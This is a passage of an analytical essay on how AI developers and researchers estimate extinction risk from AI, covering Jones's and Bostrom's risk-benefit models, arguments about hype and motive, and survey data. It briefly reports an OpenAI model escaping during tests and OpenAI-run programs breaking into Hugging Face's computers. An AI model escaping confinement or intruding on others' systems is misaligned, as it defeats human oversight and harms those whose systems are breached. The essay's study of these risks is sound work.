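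Another argument is that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to make them safe. Down To Earth compares this to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. OpenAI's version is "iterative deployment", in which it releases each model and learns from its problems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then study the system itself in confinement and use its help. He guesses that the fastest progress would last for weeks or months. This would justify building the system and then pausing before wide deployment, but not releasing it quickly. The argument is weaker if the system might escape during the tests, as one of OpenAI's models did in September.

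Developers also say the benefits could be worth the risk. Economists and philosophers have worked out how large those benefits would have to be.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. He estimated that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In his model, society should use the AI until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

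How soon that happens depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would multiply consumption by 55 and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all, because the ratio is 5, which is already below the multiple of six.

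Jones also considered a single, immediate risk. If U₀ is the welfare that people can expect without AI and U₁ the welfare they can expect if AI succeeds, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − U₀/U₁. This is the B/(B + L) rule again, since catastrophe destroys U₀ and success adds U₁ − U₀. He assumed that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. These are the highest acceptable risks:

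| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because consumption can benefit a person only so much. Longer lives justify much more. With γ at 2, a developer who thinks AI will bring fast growth and halve mortality could accept Amodei's 25 percent, while one who expects only the growth should stop at about 5 percent.

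Jones calls his annual risk figures "completely made up", and he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. His model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which many would reject. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves mortality, those generations benefit too, and in one of his examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent.

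### An operation for a fatal condition

Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that 170,000 people already die every day. His calculation counts only people who are now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises their life expectancy if:

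(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 97.1 percent

Here L is the 40 years people would lose and B is the 1,360 years they would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Waiting is another option, so Bostrom asked how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the initial risk and r the rate at which that risk declines, the best delay is:

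t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about eight months. Another year of research would cut the risk by two percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die in that year, and four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to benefit. The two effects almost cancel out. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years.

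The eight-month delay depends heavily on the death rate. A constant 2.5 percent a year gives the right life expectancy, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. With that figure, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years. The people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, so the best delay under Bostrom's other assumptions is probably somewhat shorter than eleven years, but much longer than eight months.

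Whether to launch also depends on people's preferences. If the risk is 50 percent and research can't reduce it, people who value all future years equally should launch at once, while people who discount the future by 3 percent a year should never launch. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and some of his models allow for this. In his summary, the results favour moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it, but he says they do not by themselves support any policy. He leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a very long delay if it made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58 he has fewer years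 to lose than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

A developer who holds assumptions like these can therefore accept a substantial risk without being fascinated by AGI or underestimating the danger. But Jones's limits range from under 2 percent to over 95 percent, so someone who already wants to build AGI can easily pick assumptions that allow it. Both papers also appeared after the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had started their companies. The founders may have reasoned similarly, but few have published the values of B and L they used.

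The two models also imply that successful AI developers should be more cautious than most people if they considered only their own welfare. Jones concludes that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble on AI, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Bostrom likewise expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an early launch. Successful AI developers are rich, and many are young and healthy. A developer who is more eager than most people must think that the risk is lower, care about people worse off than himself, or want something that the models omit. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence, and a lifelong wish to see AGI would be another such motive.

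## Motives for exaggerating the risk

Fascination with AGI could raise developers' risk estimates, whereas the argument that it makes them complacent requires it to lower them. A person who fears a takeover by superintelligence has to believe that superintelligence is coming and that it will be enormously powerful, and someone in awe of the technology easily believes both. In the earlier example, a developer who thought superintelligence was 90 percent likely put the risk of catastrophe at 10.8 percent. If awe explains the 90 percent, and a less fascinated observer who agrees about everything else would say 30 percent, the observer's estimate of the risk is 3.6 percent.

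Critics who think that developers exaggerate the danger disagree about how deliberate this is. Some regard the warnings as marketing, others as a sincere belief that resembles a religion. A more ordinary suspicion is that people want their work to matter, and no work could matter more than deciding whether humanity survives. The same person could have all of these motives, but the evidence for each would differ. For example, evidence that a developer doesn't believe their own estimate of the risk would point to marketing rather than sincere belief.

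### Warnings as advertising

The hype thesis is the claim that developers overstate AI's dangers because doing so makes their work look more powerful. The science writer Philip Ball argued for it in October 2026 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the magazine Prospect. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger had publicly supported him. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from. He argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the danger is part of the myth, because only a work of genius could be so dangerous. He objects to the assumption that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone, and does not much care whether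 10 percent is too high.

Other critics argue that developers have a commercial motive for exaggerating the risk. A warning about AI's power may advertise it better than a boast would, because the warning sounds responsible rather than like a sales pitch. It may also draw regulators' attention to distant catastrophes and away from the faults of products already on sale.

Ball's own examples don't fit deliberate marketing very well. Coxon accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to promote either company. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but he probably worried about AI before he had a stake in the company. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of data from MIRI's tax filings, lists him as an employee from 2020 to 2022, when MIRI had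 already been warning about superintelligence for many years.

Ball also writes that the technology companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, which makes his account more plausible but means that it no longer describes marketing.

### What the heads of technology companies say

Until at least late 2024, most leaders of the companies with the most AI to sell played down the danger. If talk of extinction sold AI, they should have talked about it most. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Huang, whose company Nvidia has profited enormously from the AI boom, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it.

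Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, seems to have expected warnings about AI to hurt his business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

There were exceptions. Pichai said in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed that year's statement on extinction. But the general pattern is strong evidence that the largest technology companies did not invent the danger together, and so is the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI to a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety rules on the makers of the largest models. A company raising fears to get rules that would burden its smaller rivals should have welcomed at least some version of such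 a bill.

The evidence is weaker against a narrower version of the hype thesis, in which only young companies exaggerate the risk, to attract investors and recruits. Altman is the best example. He published a warning about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015 and co-founded OpenAI later that year, promising to develop AI safely. By November 2023, when ChatGPT had made the company famous, he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". In 2024 he published an essay about the coming age of AI that did not mention extinction. A cynic would conclude that he used the fear to raise money and dropped it when it might lead to regulation.

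But he wrote the 2015 warning before he had an AI company to promote, and Bostrom had made the same argument a year earlier in *Superintelligence*. He may have meant the warning and softened it later to protect a growing business, in which case the distortion is in his reassurances. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace frontier development. The cynic's story did not predict this, although it could easily be extended to cover it.

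Amodei published his call for a slower pace about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so he may have been advertising the power of its models to investors. But if he had said nothing, critics could have accused him of hiding the danger to protect the sale.

### The argument that the warnings are a distraction

Many critics object to the effects of the warnings, whatever the motive behind them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out this objection as a formal argument. According to the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, a policy debate dominated by technology executives who favour self-regulation, companies that steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The conclusion is that such talk distracts people from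 the harm that AI does today, such as spreading misinformation or treating people unfairly.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this argument. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were debating extinction, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the funding and the worry. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right.

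Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one problem must come at the expense of another, and they cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising. This argument is less convincing, because interest in almost everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT, and interest in present harms might have grown faster without the competition. They concede that there could be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might help with a present harm but do nothing about an existential one.

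Even a sound version of the argument would not show that anyone exaggerates the risk, because one real danger can distract people from another. The motives of those who reject the argument can also be questioned. Risto Uuk, for example, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. A hostile reader could dismiss the paper for that reason without finding any mistake in it.

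### Belief that resembles religion

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the best-known account of sincere exaggeration in a 2024 paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are overlapping movements concerned with the far future and with improving humanity through technology or reason. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they are much of the reason people want to build AGI. On this view, the hope that AGI will bring utopia and the fear that it will kill everyone belong to the same set of beliefs.

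In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would leave their bodies and live for ever as software, with Jewish and Christian writers who expected a new world and glorified bodies. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that Silicon Valley's visions of superintelligence and space empires have little scientific basis and attract people partly because they promise to overcome death. In the popular press, Bucar's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) describes technology leaders' beliefs about the future with the theological word "eschatology", meaning a doctrine of how the world ends.

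The comparison with religion fits some people well. De Garis wrote about gods and his own religious awe. Yudkowsky first expected a supremely moral superintelligence and later one that would kill everyone, so he may have kept the structure of a religious belief and changed only the outcome it predicts.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are "more theology than science", because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, explain their ideas through parables, and allow only salvation or extinction. They also think no evidence could refute these arguments, because Yudkowsky and Soares take a chatbot's bad behaviour as a sign of alien motives and explain its good behaviour by saying its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett et al.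 compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

The complaint has some merit, but it also applies to their own theory. They expect developers to find and fix problems in one version of AI after another, as engineers did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares think such fixes will seem to work until a system is strong enough to resist them. Both theories are compatible with today's friendly chatbots, so the chatbots' behavior can't show which is right.

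A resemblance to religion is also weak evidence that a belief is false. An astronomer who found a large asteroid on course for Earth would announce that the end was near and that few people understood how to prevent it. He would differ from a prophet in that other astronomers could check his calculations.

### The wish to matter

A mathematician and computer scientist who once believed in existential risk from AI has blamed that belief on three biases, one of which was a wish for significance. Their mathematical skill already brought them money, enjoyment and respect. All they still wanted was a role in the fate of the universe, and a career in AI safety seemed to offer one.

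Another bias came from language. The phrase "self-driving car" suggests a driver with intentions, whereas "pre-driven car" would suggest a machine that follows its manufacturer's rules until it meets a situation the manufacturer did not foresee. The last bias came from how people write numbers. They write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten with a huge exponent, but they usually write probabilities as ordinary percentages. Hardly anyone feels comfortable writing a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point, so people may give a tiny risk a probability that is far too high. Multiplying that probability by all those future lives then makes the risk seem to outweigh every other problem.

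The mathematician's account is personal testimony, like Yudkowsky's account of his own youth, but the two conflict. Yudkowsky believes that a love of technology hid the danger from him, while the mathematician attributes a belief in a nonexistent danger to ambition. Both were explaining opinions they had already given up, and people are tempted to find discreditable causes for such opinions.

The proposed corrections can also go wrong. Plainer language does not always make a danger look smaller. "Programs that OpenAI was running broke into another company's computers" is no more comforting than the usual description of the attack on Hugging Face. Numbers can express more certainty than anyone's knowledge of AI justifies. The mathematician suggested that the chance of safety work being effective could be below 10^−50, which is less likely than getting heads on 166 coin tosses in a row.

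People who warn about extinction want to matter, but so do others in the debate. A developer who hopes to cure cancer with AGI has a motive to believe that the project is safe enough to continue. A researcher who studies biased algorithms has a motive to believe that bias deserves the attention extinction is getting.

### The finances of MIRI and Mechanize

In January 2026, a quarrel about two small organisations showed how easily each side can accuse the other of a financial motive. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had founded the company Mechanize the year before. It makes simulated workplaces in which AI labs train their models, and its long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) called the potential market "absurdly large", because workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year.

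The quarrel began when someone reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on unfalsifiable stories in an online forum. One reader found the arguments reasonable but could not trust them, because Barnett and his colleagues had founded a business to speed AI up. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was very low.

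The salaries are about right. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that in 2024 it paid Yudkowsky $599,970 and Soares $236,614, apart from smaller amounts of other compensation. But the earlier filings complicate the accusation:

| Year | Contributions to MIRI | Yudkowsky's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $103,120 |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $125,000 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $166,490 |
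| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $188,233 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $573,477 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $599,970 |

Yudkowsky had been worried about superintelligence for about two decades before his pay tripled in 2023, so the salary cannot have caused the belief. Donors were not rewarding MIRI more and more for its warnings either. In ProPublica's figures for 2010 to 2024, contributions were lowest in 2024, when they were less than Yudkowsky's pay. MIRI spent $6.5 million that year and covered most of it from its reserves, which had grown enormously in 2021.

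However, a salary can help to preserve a belief that it didn't create. Yudkowsky has more to lose by changing his mind now than he had in 2014. He says that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency separately from MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to speak or change his mind. He also points out that he has changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he began to think that alignment might be a problem, and told a funder who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI. In the early 2020s he concluded that alignment research would not succeed in time, and MIRI turned mainly to warning the public. Both changes put his income at some risk, but they were towards greater alarm, so they don't show that he could easily become less alarmed.

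Barnett's defence is similar. He says he was publicly sceptical of arguments for AI risk from at least 2023, before he intended to start a company, and that writing essays is a poor way for him to get rich. He concedes that money is a more plausible influence on him than on Yudkowsky, because he stands to gain far more. He thinks friends and colleagues generally influence people's opinions on such matters more than money does. This could apply to both men, since each belongs to a circle that approves of what he says.

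A smaller but more certain gain can also be the stronger temptation. If every doubling of income is worth the same to a person, a certain doubling is worth about 15 times as much as a 1 percent chance of multiplying that income by 100. A secure salary at a charity could therefore influence someone more than shares in a start-up that will probably fail. The reverse could be true if the start-up is likely to succeed, or if the person at the charity could easily earn as much elsewhere, as Soares, a former engineer at Microsoft and Google, probably could.

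### Predictions that could fail

Someone who knows only that a person runs an AI company can find a commercial motive for whatever that person says about extinction. A warning could be meant to advertise the product, and a reassurance could be meant to protect sales. Because commercial interest explains both statements equally well, neither one confirms that it is the speaker's motive.

A version of the hype thesis that predicts what companies will do can gain support from evidence, because evidence could also count against it. Suppose a company raising money has an 80 percent chance of issuing a public warning if the thesis is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. A reader who starts at 50 percent confidence in the thesis should move to 67 percent if the company warns and 25 percent if it doesn't. If the thesis's supporters would have explained silence just as readily as a warning,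 the likelihood ratio is 1 either way and the reader should stay at 50 percent.

If the warnings are deliberate marketing, the clearest prediction is that executives will sound more worried in public than in private. They should be calmer in emails released in lawsuits than in interviews. Warnings should also become more frequent before a company raises money. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could check whether the shares rise relative to other technology shares after an unexpected warning. They would have to exclude warnings that coincide with news of a more capable model, since that news alone might raise the price.

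If the belief is quasi-religious, believers should expect either paradise or ruin and give little probability to anything in between. The evidence so far fits: AGI conference-goers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave extreme outcomes a higher probability than the most cited AI researchers did. But anyone who thinks superintelligence would be very powerful, for whatever reason, should also expect extreme outcomes. Believers might also be expected to predict that AGI will arrive within their own lifetimes, but Grace found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and the dates they gave. A stronger test would be to ask people now which results over the next two years would halve their risk estimates, and then see whether they lower their estimates if those results arrive.

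Researchers could test whether the wish to matter raises risk estimates by following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place on an AI safety training programme. The two groups should have similar opinions when they apply. If the wish does raise estimates, those who got in should give higher ones a few years later. But they would also have learned more about the subject, which might raise their estimates for good reasons. It would therefore help if the programme randomly assigned members to work on different dangers, such as engineered viruses or loss of control. If members tended to see their own assigned danger as the greatest, their general knowledge of the subject could not easily explain it.

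Asking developers for a single p(doom) would be a poor way to test whether fascination with AGI raises or lowers their estimates, because an error about how likely superintelligence is could cancel out an opposite error about how hard alignment is. Researchers should ask separately for the probability that superintelligence arrives and the probability that alignment fails, and check whether either varies with how long a developer has wanted AGI.

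## Comparing the estimates of different groups

The most direct way to test for wishful thinking about AGI is to look at when people predict it will arrive. People who long to see a technology might persuade themselves that it will arrive in their lifetime. The writer Kevin Kelly called a strong version of this idea the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions of a future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime.

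AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two matched in every case. But Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept Maes's data.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 predictions in MIRI's collection to a single median date and used them to test the Maes-Garreau law. They found no evidence that people tend to predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions looked much like earlier ones that had already failed.

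AI Impacts analysed the same collection differently, by correlating each predictor's age with the years until the predicted date. Under the law, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict AI in a little under 50 years, and a 60-year-old in a little under 20, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03 percent of the variation. With fewer than 100 predictions, a true correlation of about −0.2 could easily have gone undetected. The result is therefore strong evidence against the law as Kelly stated it, but not against a mild tendency in the same direction.

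People could also hope to see AGI without adjusting their predictions to their age. A 25-year-old and a 55-year-old can both expect to be alive in 20 years, so a wish to see AGI could help explain why predictions that AGI is 15 to 25 years away are so common. But such dates would also suit anyone who wants to make an exciting prediction that nobody can check for a while.

AI Impacts suggests that the law might hold for mind uploading and not for human-level AI, because uploading might save the predictor from death. But a developer who simply wants to meet AGI has as much reason to hope for an early date as someone who wants to live for ever.

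All of this evidence tests hopes about when AGI will arrive, so it doesn't show whether wanting AGI makes people underrate its dangers. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would come closer to testing this. Its own surveys of AI researchers contain slight evidence on the question.

### What AI researchers said in 2023 and 2024

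*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from October 2023. The team emailed every researcher they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. The team offered $50 for taking part, and their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

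For one question, respondents were asked to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher standard than AGI. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. Overall, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

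A researcher's enthusiasm about AI is therefore a poor guide to their risk estimate. Researchers commonly have both hopes and fears about AI, and Amodei, who has high hopes and serious fears, is an extreme case.

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction more directly, and randomly gave each person one of three wordings. The general version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent, both for this version and for one that specified the next 100 years. It was 10 percent for the version that specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

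The higher median for the question about loss of control is odd, because any catastrophe caused by a loss of control would also count under the general question, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. But the difference is also smaller than it looks, because people like round numbers. Of those who saw the general question, 47 percent gave an answer of at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent of those who saw the question about control. This difference of four percentage points doubled the median to 10 percent because it brought the share above half.

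The same caution applies to the next survey in the series. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), but other measures show that researchers had become only somewhat more worried. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, and the share of people who answered at least 10 percent across all three wordings rose from about 47 to 51 percent.

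The researchers also disagreed widely with one another. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 results, the least worried quarter put the risk at 1 percent or less, and the most worried quarter put it at 25 percent or more. These researchers publish at the same conferences and know much the same technical material. Explaining why one profession gives higher estimates than another leaves most of this disagreement unexplained.

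Opinions about the pace of AI may have changed more. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster progress would. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change could be smaller than it seems.

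### Who answered, and where they worked

If worried researchers were more willing to respond than others, the surveys would exaggerate the profession's concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. The best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5 percent among people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear.

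The surveys' funding could raise suspicion too, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2023 survey, also fund work to reduce existential risk. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it went to respondents to make the sample less biased. The questions and anonymised answers are public, so a sceptic can check them without settling what the funders wanted.

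For the claim about fascination, the more serious gap is in the data on developers. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was only 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents. The newer survey probably under-represented staff of frontier AI companies, according to Portfolio, because those companies have been publishing less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

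Among those who replied in 2023, people in industry and universities gave similar estimates. Both groups gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, while the median for an extremely good outcome was 12.75 percent in industry and 10 percent in universities. If working for a company strongly lowered people's estimates of extinction risk, the industry median should have been lower. But "industry" includes many people whose employers have no plan to build AGI, so a strong effect inside OpenAI or Anthropic might not show up in the median.

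Respondents' estimates differed more by where they had studied than by where they worked. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task about 11 years sooner than the others. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15 percent, compared with 10 percent for the rest. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also higher, at 10 percent compared with 5 percent for North Americans and Europeans. AI Impacts said that a link between early dates and high hopes would suggest wishful thinking, and the group with Asian degrees showed a similar pattern. But a wish for AGI to turn out well doesn't explain why this group was also more fearful. A belief that AI will be very powerful would explain the early dates, the hope and the fear. However, respondents from different regions differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show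 that the same individuals were both hopeful and afraid.

Outsiders know the views of frontier developers mainly from those who choose to speak. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech technology site SMARTmania describes them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 percent, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk.

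Palisade admits that the twelve interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her as well, because a lab pays her. The interviews show that some people inside the companies hold very high estimates, but not how many of their colleagues would put the risk at, say, 1 percent.

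### Does knowledge cause worry?

In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought little about them gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues warn that people may have thought about the subject because they were already worried.

One table in their paper suggests a far larger difference. In it, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. But another table gives both groups a median of 5 percent for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71 percent of one group answered above 10. The 71 and 34 percent figures are probably a mistake.

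Field surveyed 111 AI experts and looked more closely at their knowledge. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about a tenth replied. He asked how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of the term or knew only the name.

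The better people knew this term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

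Field thinks some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, some developers may underestimate existential risk because they have never studied alignment, rather than because of a childhood love of computers.

But here too, people may have been worried before they learned the term. Safety researchers are both worried about the risks and familiar with the vocabulary, and even the ten or so in Field's sample could create the correlation. They averaged 1.57 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If safety researchers also averaged two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, which Field scored from 0 to 4, and the standard deviation of those scores was 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.19 even if knowing the term made no difference within either group.

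Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. People who worry about superintelligence may have spent their time on different questions, so it would be just as hasty to use his reasoning to conclude that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

The survey included an experiment to test whether reading warnings about AI changes people's opinions. Participants read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings, including a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field could not show that the texts had caused the change. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument,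 but it is not strong, because only 87 people got as far as the experiment, about 22 per text, and a short extract is a poor substitute for years of study.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Those who knew a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, and those who knew a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

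Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were no more worried than people who knew less. This seems to contradict Field, but everyone in the room had chosen to hear a talk based on a book with a frightening title. Newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to come, so this audience can't be used to judge how knowledge and worry are related in general. Soares was also measuring his own persuasiveness, and people who have just heard a speaker may give him the answer he hopes for.

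Arguments can evidently raise newcomers' estimates for at least an evening. None of these surveys followed people for years as they learned about AI, so they can't show whether longer study also raises estimates. For now, a developer's ignorance of alignment research is a reason to trust his estimate less, but the correlation between knowing that research and worrying about AI doesn't show how much his estimate would change if he learned more.

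### The groups side by side

The groups' estimates vary by a factor of more than a hundred. The lowest come from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, who took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Grace and colleagues report the superforecasters' estimates alongside those of AI experts in the same tournament. The AI safety leaders in the table were attending a summit on existential risk.

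| Group | Asked in | Median estimate | What the question covered | How people came to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 | Joined a forecasting tournament |
| AI experts | 2022 | 3% | Extinction by 2100 | Joined the same tournament |
| AI authors | October 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no period | Emails to authors at six venues; 15% replied |
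| AI authors | December 2024 | 10% | The same | Emails to authors at six venues; 10% replied |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Attended the summit and agreed to share their answers |
| 89 members of a Harvard audience | March 2026, before the talk | 40–60% | As for AI authors, but assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded | Came to the talk and answered twice |
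| The same audience | March 2026, after the talk | 60–80% | The same | The same |

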